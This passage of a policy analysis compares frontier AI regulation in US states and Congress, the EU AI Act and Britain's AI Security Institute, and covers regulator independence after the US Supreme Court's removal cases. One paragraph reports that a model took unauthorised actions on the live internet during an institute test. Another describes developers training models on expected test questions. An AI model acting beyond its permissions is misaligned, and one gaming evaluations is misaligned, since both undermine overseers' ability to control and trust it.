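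The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. A state law on what a chatbot may tell a child appears to regulate deployment, but a developer may have to retrain the model to comply. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "weaponize" the provision in court. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the existing floor of state protections into a federal ceiling. Some conservatives also objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

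In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would also create a federal regulator. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 9 would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate deployers and users, and set terms for their own purchases. The October suits against OpenAI would therefore probably survive. The sponsors say the ban covers "new" obligations but name SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets, so it is unclear whether the ban applies to existing laws. Congress should clarify this before a court has to decide.

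State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal rules. This would help guard against favouritism, because a president who wanted to spare a friendly company could not stop a state from suing it. The drawback is that different attorneys general may interpret the same rule differently.

Section 9 would also leave a gap, because the bill requires a safety framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI development in that period would need a framework under the state laws but not under the federal bill, and states could no longer require one. The federal bill is broader than the state laws on incidents, though, since losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

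A policy director at AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI developers, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to it and would accept preemption only where Congress sets strong standards of its own.

Trahan has since moved towards that position. Her revised outline of 19 November would make the federal law a floor, letting more protective state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

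A federal floor lets states keep enforcing their own laws if a later administration stops enforcing the federal rules, but it is less simple and requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Illinois gives developers less time to report an incident than California does, but both states define an incident more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. If a federal law combined the broader definition with a 15-day deadline, a court might have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses.

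Section 17 of the Illinois law offers a way around part of this problem. It lets a developer comply by following a federal regime if the state's emergency management agency finds that regime at least substantially equivalent, including on audits. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. A developer could then follow one national rule while it lasted, and the state duties would apply again if Congress or a new president weakened it. State officials would still have to judge equivalence, so it would help developers if the officials published their criteria before any federal law passed.

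## The European Union's model rules and Britain's AI Security Institute

The European Union's AI Act lets officials test a frontier model and order it off the market, which none of the three American state laws allows. The Act also applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. Britain has no comparable statute. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the world's most capable models, but only because their developers agreed.

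### The computing threshold and who can move it

The Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models that can do many kinds of task and are capable enough to cause harm on a European scale. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and there is no revenue test. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

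A developer can therefore check its planned computing against the threshold before training, but it cannot rule out a later designation. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that leading models could need less computing, and the power to designate lets the Commission catch such models. This power also leaves companies just below the threshold with some uncertainty.

The Commission must update the threshold when the technology requires it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months or withdraw the Commission's power. This procedure is a sensible compromise between California's definition, which only the Legislature can change, and an is-informed letter. European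 developers normally get a few months' warning, and two other institutions can stop a change that looks aimed at a single company.

### Duties, the code of practice and fines

*GPAI models*, a compliance guide, quotes the main duties. A developer must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model in this category.

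California holds developers to their own promises, while the EU requires them to reduce the risks regardless of what they have promised. A developer therefore gains nothing under the EU's rules by writing a vague framework. But a duty to "assess and mitigate" does not specify how much testing is enough.

A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. According to EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing therefore gives a developer a written text to follow, instead of leaving it to argue with officials about what compliance requires. Most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta publicly refused in July 2025.

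The code gives companies less protection than a technical standard would. The Parliament and Council state that codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so the Commission could still find a breach by a company that had complied fully with the code. The company's commitments under the code could still reduce any fine, because the Commission must consider them when setting the amount.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion, far more than the state laws allow for a violation. Because fines can be this large, it matters who decides them and how.

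The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office spent the year in between holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office still prefers these talks and treats its formal powers as a fallback. Companies can learn a good deal from the talks about what officials expect, but because the talks are private, a developer cannot easily tell whether the office has asked as much of its competitors.

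### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission has sole responsibility for enforcing the model rules, and it also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade agreements. National governments nominate the commissioners, most of whom are politicians. A commissioner who wanted a trade concession from Washington would have a reason to be lenient with an American developer, or to threaten one. According to Mondaq, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September 2026 that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow frontier development. Such talks are not improper, but the Commission can also fine the companies she invites.

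Funding is another weak point. The amended Act promises the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office must still compete for funds each year. It also lacks the kind of fees that New York and Illinois charge developers.

In the arrangement's defence, EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can hand to a separate agency. The Commission has also fined large American companies under competition law for decades from the same political position. Its decisions have to hold up in court, so officials have a reason to build careful cases.

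The procedure for imposing fines provides most of the insulation from political pressure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer receives the documents that the findings cite, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the file. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

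Anthropic had none of this before the Pentagon excluded it. But the file does not include the Commission's internal documents and correspondence. If a commissioner wrote to the AI Office asking for a harsher finding, the developer would probably not see the message, whereas the American litigation revealed Under Secretary Michael's memo.

Outside experts provide a partial check on the technical findings. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code and weights, and can appoint experts to test it. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months, and the model's developer can object to the appointment. Members of the scientific panel can also serve as evaluators. However, the panel itself can only raise an alert, and cannot make the Commission act on a danger or stop it from acting when there is none.

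### Taking a model off the market

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that does not comply risks a fine. The Commission can require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal, a much harsher remedy, oddly does not repeat that condition. It requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission can choose whether to discuss the request with the developer first.

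The July procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. This power is Europe's nearest equivalent to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter. The main difference is that the Commission must first find, at least provisionally, that the developer has broken the Act, whereas Lutnick did not have to allege any violation.

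That requirement may be modest, since officials could treat a serious bypass of a model's safeguards as evidence that the developer had failed to reduce systemic risk. The clause also sets no time limit on the ban. The EU's general rules on product checks offer some protection and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also apply to model developers. Those rules require officials to state the exact grounds for a measure. If urgency prevents a hearing beforehand, officials must hold one as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. An automatic expiry date would offer better protection, because officials would have to justify continuing the ban.

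### The amendments of 2026

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before much of it had taken effect. The package, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the first substantive changes to the Act since 2024, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which the Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The package delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, but did not change the timetable for frontier models.

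| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament and Council explained the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission also cited consultations with affected organisations during 2025. Political pressure was strong throughout that year. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies,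 including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered frontier models.

They did not get the pause they wanted for models. The delay applied to rules that lacked standards, which supports the official explanation, though the Commission might have kept to its original dates if fewer powerful people had asked for a delay. The package also banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so it wasn't purely deregulatory.

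Frontier developers did see some smaller changes. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice through a formal measure that national representatives voted on. It now publishes its own assessment of the code's adequacy after considering the opinion of a board of national representatives. This is quicker but gives the code a weaker legal footing. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. That should make enforcement more consistent than leaving them to authorities in 27 countries, while concentrating more power in the Commission.

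Even a statute that legislators amend before it fully applies gives companies more certainty than no statute. Changing the AI Act took eight months of public procedure and the consent of two institutions. Companies could read the drafts, whereas American developers had no draft of Lutnick's letter. The core model duties also took effect on the dates legislators set in 2024, despite a campaign to delay them.

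But the reopening was costly for companies that had prepared early. The final text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to start, which Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute. Companies that had finished their compliance work on time had spent the money 16 months earlier than necessary, while competitors that had waited lost nothing. Next time, more companies may wait and lobby for another delay.

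The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it decided the standards were ready, or on set final dates at the latest. The Parliament and Council limited the damage by choosing fixed dates instead, so companies can plan without guessing when the Commission will act. Publishing the standards well before those dates would improve predictability more than any further amendment.

### Britain's institute and its voluntary access

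Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, has an annual budget of about £66 million and employs more than 100 technical staff, many of them from frontier developers. The equivalent American body gets about $10 million a year. Few other governments could evaluate a frontier model as well without the developer's help.

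The institute has also published results that officials elsewhere can use. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated hacking targets, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. In August the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic replied that the model's safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access, according to *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı* in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya.

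The institute's independence rests on custom. Ministers created it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so they can change its leadership or remit without passing a law. They changed the remit in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on security threats rather than bias or free speech. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, delay a release or punish anyone.

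The institute needs a company's permission to test a model before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited number of vetted American organisations without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the institute's first exclusion from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that month. The Financial Times, as summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, reported that some British officials suspected the US government had asked Anthropic to refuse, though nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said earlier that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That is consistent with the officials'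 suspicion but doesn't prove it. The timing, a month after the institute's awkward report on Mythos 5, may be a coincidence. Even so, the need for permission gives the institute a reason to hesitate before embarrassing a company.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its next models. By early December, however, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Such intermittent access is still a poor basis for planning, because ministers cannot know in advance which models their experts will have examined.

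Voluntary testing has advantages. A developer may share more with scientists who cannot fine it, and politicians gain little by pressuring a body that cannot block a release. The institute also separates technical findings from decisions about what to do with them, but in Britain nobody has the legal power to make those decisions.

A British statute would have helped less with Mythos 5.1 than its supporters suggest, because Anthropic did not offer the model in Britain. The EU's law applies to developers that place models on the European market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so a model sold only in America may fall outside it. US export controls could also bar a developer from giving a model's weights to a foreign regulator without a licence. A British law would work best where a developer wanted British customers and the US government did not object.

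### The call for a British regulator

On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both Houses, called for an AI bill. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee said that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor stop a dangerous one. It wants an independent oversight body to set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The body could also test new systems and withdraw risky ones. The committee would also put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. OpenAI had recently also asked for AI-specific rules in Britain with the institute at their centre.

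An independent body would address the main weakness of the EU's arrangement, though its powers would need equally careful limits. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one regulator for every sector may lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare. The committee's remit is also much wider than frontier models, covering discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes that the committee's proposed prohibitions extend to developing very powerful systems, with the details left to a public consultation. Until those details were written, a developer could not tell which of its future models the law would forbid. A short bill giving the institute a duty to test, a right of access to models sold in Britain and protection for its director would be easier to pass, and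 its effects would be easier to predict.

The government first responded through a spokesperson, who said that Britain hosts the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. That is a fair claim about money and staff, but the committee had complained about the institute's powers. The government's formal reply was due by 14 November.

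Prime Minister Andy Burnham responded on 30 November by calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, since a British law alone could not secure access to a model that an American company keeps in the United States. But Britain could give the institute a legal basis, or protect its director from dismissal, without any other country's agreement. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which brings policy closer to ministers at a time when the parliamentary committee wants enforcement to be more independent of them.

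## The Federal Reserve and the end of removal protection at other US agencies

The US Congress has largely lost the power to protect regulators from dismissal, which Britain's Parliament could do for the director of its AI institute with a short statute. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. In a separate ruling that day, it upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Anyone designing an American AI regulator needs to know why the Court treated the Fed differently, and how much of the Fed's independence comes from sources other than removal protection.

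### What Humphrey's Executor allowed

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner with most of a seven-year term left. Roosevelt gave no cause, although the FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC exercised none of the president's executive power, and that it acted for Congress when it filled in the details of a general law and for the courts when it heard cases.

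Congress could therefore create agencies whose heads the president appointed but could not freely dismiss. Within weeks, the House added removal protection to a bill creating the National Labor Relations Board and cited the decision as its reason. Dozens of agencies followed, overseeing matters from energy markets to consumer products.

### What Slaughter ended

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow the 1935 precedent. The Supreme Court overturned that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

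Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power". It issues rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. The majority reasoned that an agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties is using the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss its leaders. By that test, almost any body that could order a developer to withdraw a model, or fine it for refusing, would come under presidential control.

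Formally, the ruling covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as legally precarious, including at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where Trump had already dismissed a member. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts larger policy swings from one administration to the next. A developer deciding whether to spend money on compliance would then have less reason to expect a rule to outlast the president who made it.

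### The accountability argument and the dissent's reply

Roberts based the ruling on accountability. He reasoned that voters elect one president, who cannot carry out every law alone and so acts through subordinates. If the president cannot dismiss those subordinates, voters cannot sensibly blame the president for what the subordinates do, and cannot dismiss them directly either. Roberts added that agencies free of presidential control do not escape politics, because they tend to become more responsive to Congress, which writes their statutes and usually controls their money.

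Slaughter proposed that courts should uphold any removal limit that Congress had reasonable grounds to adopt. Roberts replied that this would let Congress take over the Commerce Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department by limiting removal there too. This is a strong objection to Slaughter's test but a weaker one to the old rule, because Congress never did this in the ninety years it had under that rule.

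Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that accountability matters but denied that the Constitution puts it above continuity and impartial administration. The president already had considerable influence over the FTC by choosing its chair, shaping its budget and removing commissioners who neglected their duties. The agency's priorities had shifted with every recent change of administration. But the president lacked the power to dismiss a commissioner for reaching an unwelcome decision. Sotomayor warned that agencies without this protection could be turned against political enemies and used to reward allies.

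She also observed that the other safeguards had depended on removal protection. The FTC's statute limits each party to three of the five seats and gives commissioners staggered seven-year terms. A president who can dismiss members at will can get around both rules, and by June the commission had only two members, both Republicans.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this concern. Presidents now control many agencies at once, and he asked whether a business out of favour with the White House could survive them all. It might fend off an investigation by the communications regulator, he wrote, and then face an FTC rule against one of its trade practices. Congress granted these powers by simple majorities but would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to take them back over a veto.

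For frontier AI, the accountability argument is most persuasive for general policy. How much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster progress is a political choice, and voters should be able to punish the people who make it. The argument is much less persuasive for decisions about whether a particular model meets a published standard. Few people will choose a president based on such decisions, and voters cannot judge decisions they never hear about. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, officials issued no order and gave no public reasons, so presidential control did little for accountability. Publishing decisions would do more, regardless of who can dismiss the official.

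### Why the Court spared the Fed

On 20 August 2025 the federal housing finance director, William Pulte, posted a letter on social media accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the central bank. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days later he told her she was dismissed, the first time in the Fed's 111 years that a president had tried to dismiss a governor. Cook denied the allegations and sued.

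By law, governors serve 14-year terms unless the president removes them "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Governor Cook in office while her case continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's reasons. He declined to define "cause" fully but set a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the official is really unfit or whether the president just wants a more agreeable replacement.

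The majority decided the case on procedure. Before dismissing Cook, Trump had to explain the evidence to her and give her a way to respond and a deadline. A written exchange would have been enough, but a social-media post linking to a news article was not. Roberts added that the right to a hearing does not depend on proving that it would change the outcome. Three months later, however, the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of an earlier hearing for Anthropic partly because one would have made no difference. The cases differ, since Cook held an office for a fixed term and Anthropic faced a procurement statute with an exception for urgency. Even so, a Fed governor now has a firmer right to answer an accusation than a company facing exclusion from Pentagon work.

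Roberts relied on history to explain why the Fed's protection did not violate the rule that the Court had just laid down for the FTC. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and private shareholders chose most of their directors. The president could appoint and remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and that the Fed continues this tradition in a more complicated economy.

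DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains the exception differently, saying that the Court placed the Fed among bodies with no executive power. That claim does not appear in the opinion and would be hard to defend, because the Fed supervises banks and can seek penalties from them. An AI agency with similar powers could not escape presidential control just by calling its work technical.

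Critics find the historical argument weak. Brookings, a think tank, calls Roberts's account of the early banks superficial. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the rulings. Justice Elena Kagan had objected in 2025, when the Court set the Fed apart in an earlier order on dismissals. She wrote that the Fed's independence had the same constitutional basis as that of the labour board and other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). The exception is easier to defend as a practical judgement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh feared that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause economic turmoil, and the government had not challenged the protection.

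Cook's position remains uncertain. After the ruling, Trump promised "appropriate action immediately" to remove her (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court allowed him to try again with proper notice, and Semafor notes that the ruling left open what would justify a future dismissal.

### Whether an AI agency could use the exception

A new AI agency almost certainly could not claim the Fed's exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for a comparable institution from the founding period before upholding removal protection at other agencies. The early Congresses created nothing resembling a body that tests and restricts a dangerous technology.

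Roberts warns in a footnote that the ruling does not let Congress give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", which limits Congress's ability to put AI oversight there instead. The Fed could probably go on examining how banks use AI as part of its existing supervision. But licensing frontier models would be a new power of the kind Roberts describes, and giving the Fed that job could endanger the protection it already has.

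Two narrower options remain open. The first is for Congress to create a specialised court, similar to the Tax Court, to hear appeals from developers whose models an agency had restricted. The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of such courts, which sit outside the ordinary judiciary, from removal. The new court would have to do nothing except decide cases, because the courts have let Trump remove members of the labour board and of the board that hears civil servants' appeals, both of which mostly adjudicate. This option is legally risky because the dissenters doubted that anyone could explain why the Tax Court should be treated differently from those boards.

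Congress could also set up a testing institute to advise it, with no power to give orders. Roberts noted that powers of an "investigative and informative nature" may simply assist the legislature, and that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. Such an institute could test models and publish the results without answering to the president. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it could not stop a release, but it would offer firmer job security. It might also struggle to get access to models, because the power to punish developers for refusing would probably count as executive.

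### Terms, money and regional banks

Removal protection is only one of the Fed's defences against political pressure. Its Board of Governors has seven members, and one 14-year term ends every two years. If nobody left early, a president would fill only two seats in a four-year term. But governors often leave early, which gives presidents more appointments. The chair's term is only four years, so a chair who wants another term has a reason to please the president.

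The Fed funds itself, mainly from interest on the securities it holds, and sets its own budget. When its costs began to exceed its income in 2022, it recorded the shortfall against future profits and kept operating without asking Congress for money. Few regulators could do that, because few can create money to buy assets. An AI agency would have to rely on fees from developers, so it would depend on a handful of companies, and its income would fall if the industry shrank.

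The 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks spread power further. Commercial banks own them, and each has its own president. A committee of the seven governors and five regional presidents sets interest rates, so a White House that controlled the Board would still face the regional presidents' five votes. According to Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, the Court has not settled whether a US president can dismiss the regional presidents. The Board can remove them, so a US president who won over four of the seven governors could eventually gain influence over the regional banks too.

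The private ownership of the Federal Reserve's regional banks would be a bad feature to copy. Commercial banks across the country share that ownership, but if the AI industry owned its regulator, the owners would be a few companies, each with a great deal to gain from a favourable decision. Regional offices would also add little, since most of the leading American developers are based in or near one city.

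### Evidence from central banks

Politicians have reason to want low interest rates before an election and to leave the resulting inflation until afterwards. An independent central bank is meant to make a government's promise of stable prices believable.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers tested this idea in a 1993 paper, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries on legal features such as who appoints their leaders and whether they must lend to the government, then compared the scores with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment.

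Data from sixteen countries cannot show whether central bank independence causes low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong lobby against inflation, especially in the financial sector, get both an independent central bank and low inflation. On that view, copying the German central bank's statute would not reproduce Germany's low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but frequent replacement of the central bank's governor did.

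Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in 2010 and found that journals had favoured striking results, but that central bank independence was still linked to lower inflation after they corrected for this. The evidence suggests that independence helps, but less than the original comparison implied, and mainly in countries where politicians respect it.

*Political Pressure on the Fed*, a 2024 working paper by Thomas Drechsel, estimates how presidential pressure on the central bank affects prices and output. Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because many contacts are harmless, Drechsel based the analysis on the period before the 1972 election, when historians know that Nixon repeatedly urged the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy. Drechsel estimated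 that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the price level by about 8% without increasing output.

The figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on one president in an unusual decade, when oil prices soared and the dollar lost its link to gold. The study is better evidence that political pressure is harmful than that legal protection prevents it. Burns had the same protection against removal as Cook, and Nixon still got much of what he wanted, since such protection doesn't stop an official from wanting to help the president.

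### Evidence from telephone and electricity regulators

Research on utilities is more relevant to the worry about favouritism in AI. In a 2006 paper, Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the fees that new telephone companies paid to connect calls through the established company's network. High fees protect the established company from competition. In the 15 countries then in the European Union, fees from 1997 to 2003 were higher where the government owned a larger share of the established company, which suggests that regulators were favouring their governments' investments. This effect was smaller where the regulator had more legal independence.

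That finding concerns how an agency treats one company when politicians have a stake in the outcome, and the American government has a stake in AI both as a customer and as an opponent in court. But the countries chose their own institutions. A government that wanted competition might have both created an independent regulator and pushed for lower fees, in which case some of the effect attributed to the regulator's independence would be due to the government.

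John Cubbin and Jon Stern (2006) studied electricity in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. Countries with a regulatory law and an autonomous regulator that was funded by licence fees and could pay above civil-service rates built more generating capacity per person. The benefit grew as the regulator gained experience. Because countries tend to adopt these features together, the study cannot show how much each one contributes, so it offers little guidance on how losing removal protection affects an agency that keeps its law and its fees.

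All these studies measure outcomes that appear every year, such as prices, connection fees and power stations. An AI regulator's main task would be to prevent rare disasters, and decades could pass before there were enough of them to compare. The research gives some reason to expect an insulated agency to treat companies more evenly, but almost no evidence on whether it would judge dangerous models more accurately.

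### How much of a test to publish

Even an independent Fed can add billions of dollars to a large bank's capital requirement by modestly changing its stress test models. Each year the Fed estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. If its models predict that a bank's main capital ratio would drop from 13% to 9.5%, the bank must hold a buffer equal to that 3.5-percentage-point drop plus a year of planned dividends. No buffer can be smaller than 2.5%.

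For years the Fed described its models in general terms but withheld important details. Banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they could not check. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed had to seek public comment on its models and scenarios. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to reduce the swings. In October it went much further and proposed to publish its full models, seek comment before changing them significantly, and consult on each year's hypothetical recession in advance. It kept existing buffers in place for 2026 while it considered the responses.

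The objection is that banks will choose their loans to suit the test. Suppose the published model predicts that in a recession one kind of property loan will lose 4% and another 6%, when both would actually lose 6%. A bank can move its lending into the first kind and reduce its required capital without becoming safer. If every bank does this, they will all enter the next recession holding the same kind of loan, whose losses the model underestimated. The Fed itself made this argument against full disclosure in earlier years. Governor Michael Barr, formerly its head of supervision, voted against the October proposal and warned that it would weaken the tests.

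Published models can also become outdated. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large American mortgage companies, had published its full stress test in a public rule. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2015 paper that the regulator left the model's key estimates unchanged for years while the mortgage market deteriorated. Both companies appeared sound under the test shortly before the government had to rescue them in 2008. The failure they describe came more from neglect than from gaming, but an agency can easily neglect a model that it can change only through public rulemaking.

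The gaming problem would be worse for an AI regulator, because a developer can train a model on the questions it expects. The classified hacking test in Trump's order of 2 June avoids this, but developers don't know what result would bring their model under review. To address both problems, an agency could publish the abilities it tests for, the scoring method and the score that triggers each consequence, while keeping the tasks secret and replacing them often.

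Developers would also need a way to challenge mistakes. In 2024 Goldman Sachs asked the Fed to reconsider the bank's stress test result, and the Fed reduced its capital buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. A developer could similarly have the right to see its own results and, where the tasks must stay secret, to have an outside expert with security clearance check the scoring.

### What Congress can still use

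*Slaughter* settles who may dismiss an agency's leaders, but Congress can still specify what those leaders must do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for agencies. The table applies this distinction between dismissal and duties to the main tools.

| Tool | Does *Slaughter* put it in doubt? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
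| Removal protection for agency heads | Yes. It is invalid at the FTC and probably at any agency with executive power | The Fed is the only confirmed exception |
| Career officials as decision-makers | Yes. The Court left their job protection unresolved | A president may be able to dismiss or overrule them |
| Narrow written criteria | No | They cannot make an official act against a favoured company |
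| Deadlines | No | The statute must say what happens if the agency misses one |
| Mandatory published reasons | No | Officials can invent reasons after deciding |
| Fast court review | No | Judges often defer on national security |
| Separate funding | Not directly | It protects an agency from Congress more than from the president |
| Quorums and supermajority votes | Not directly | They can leave an agency unable to act |

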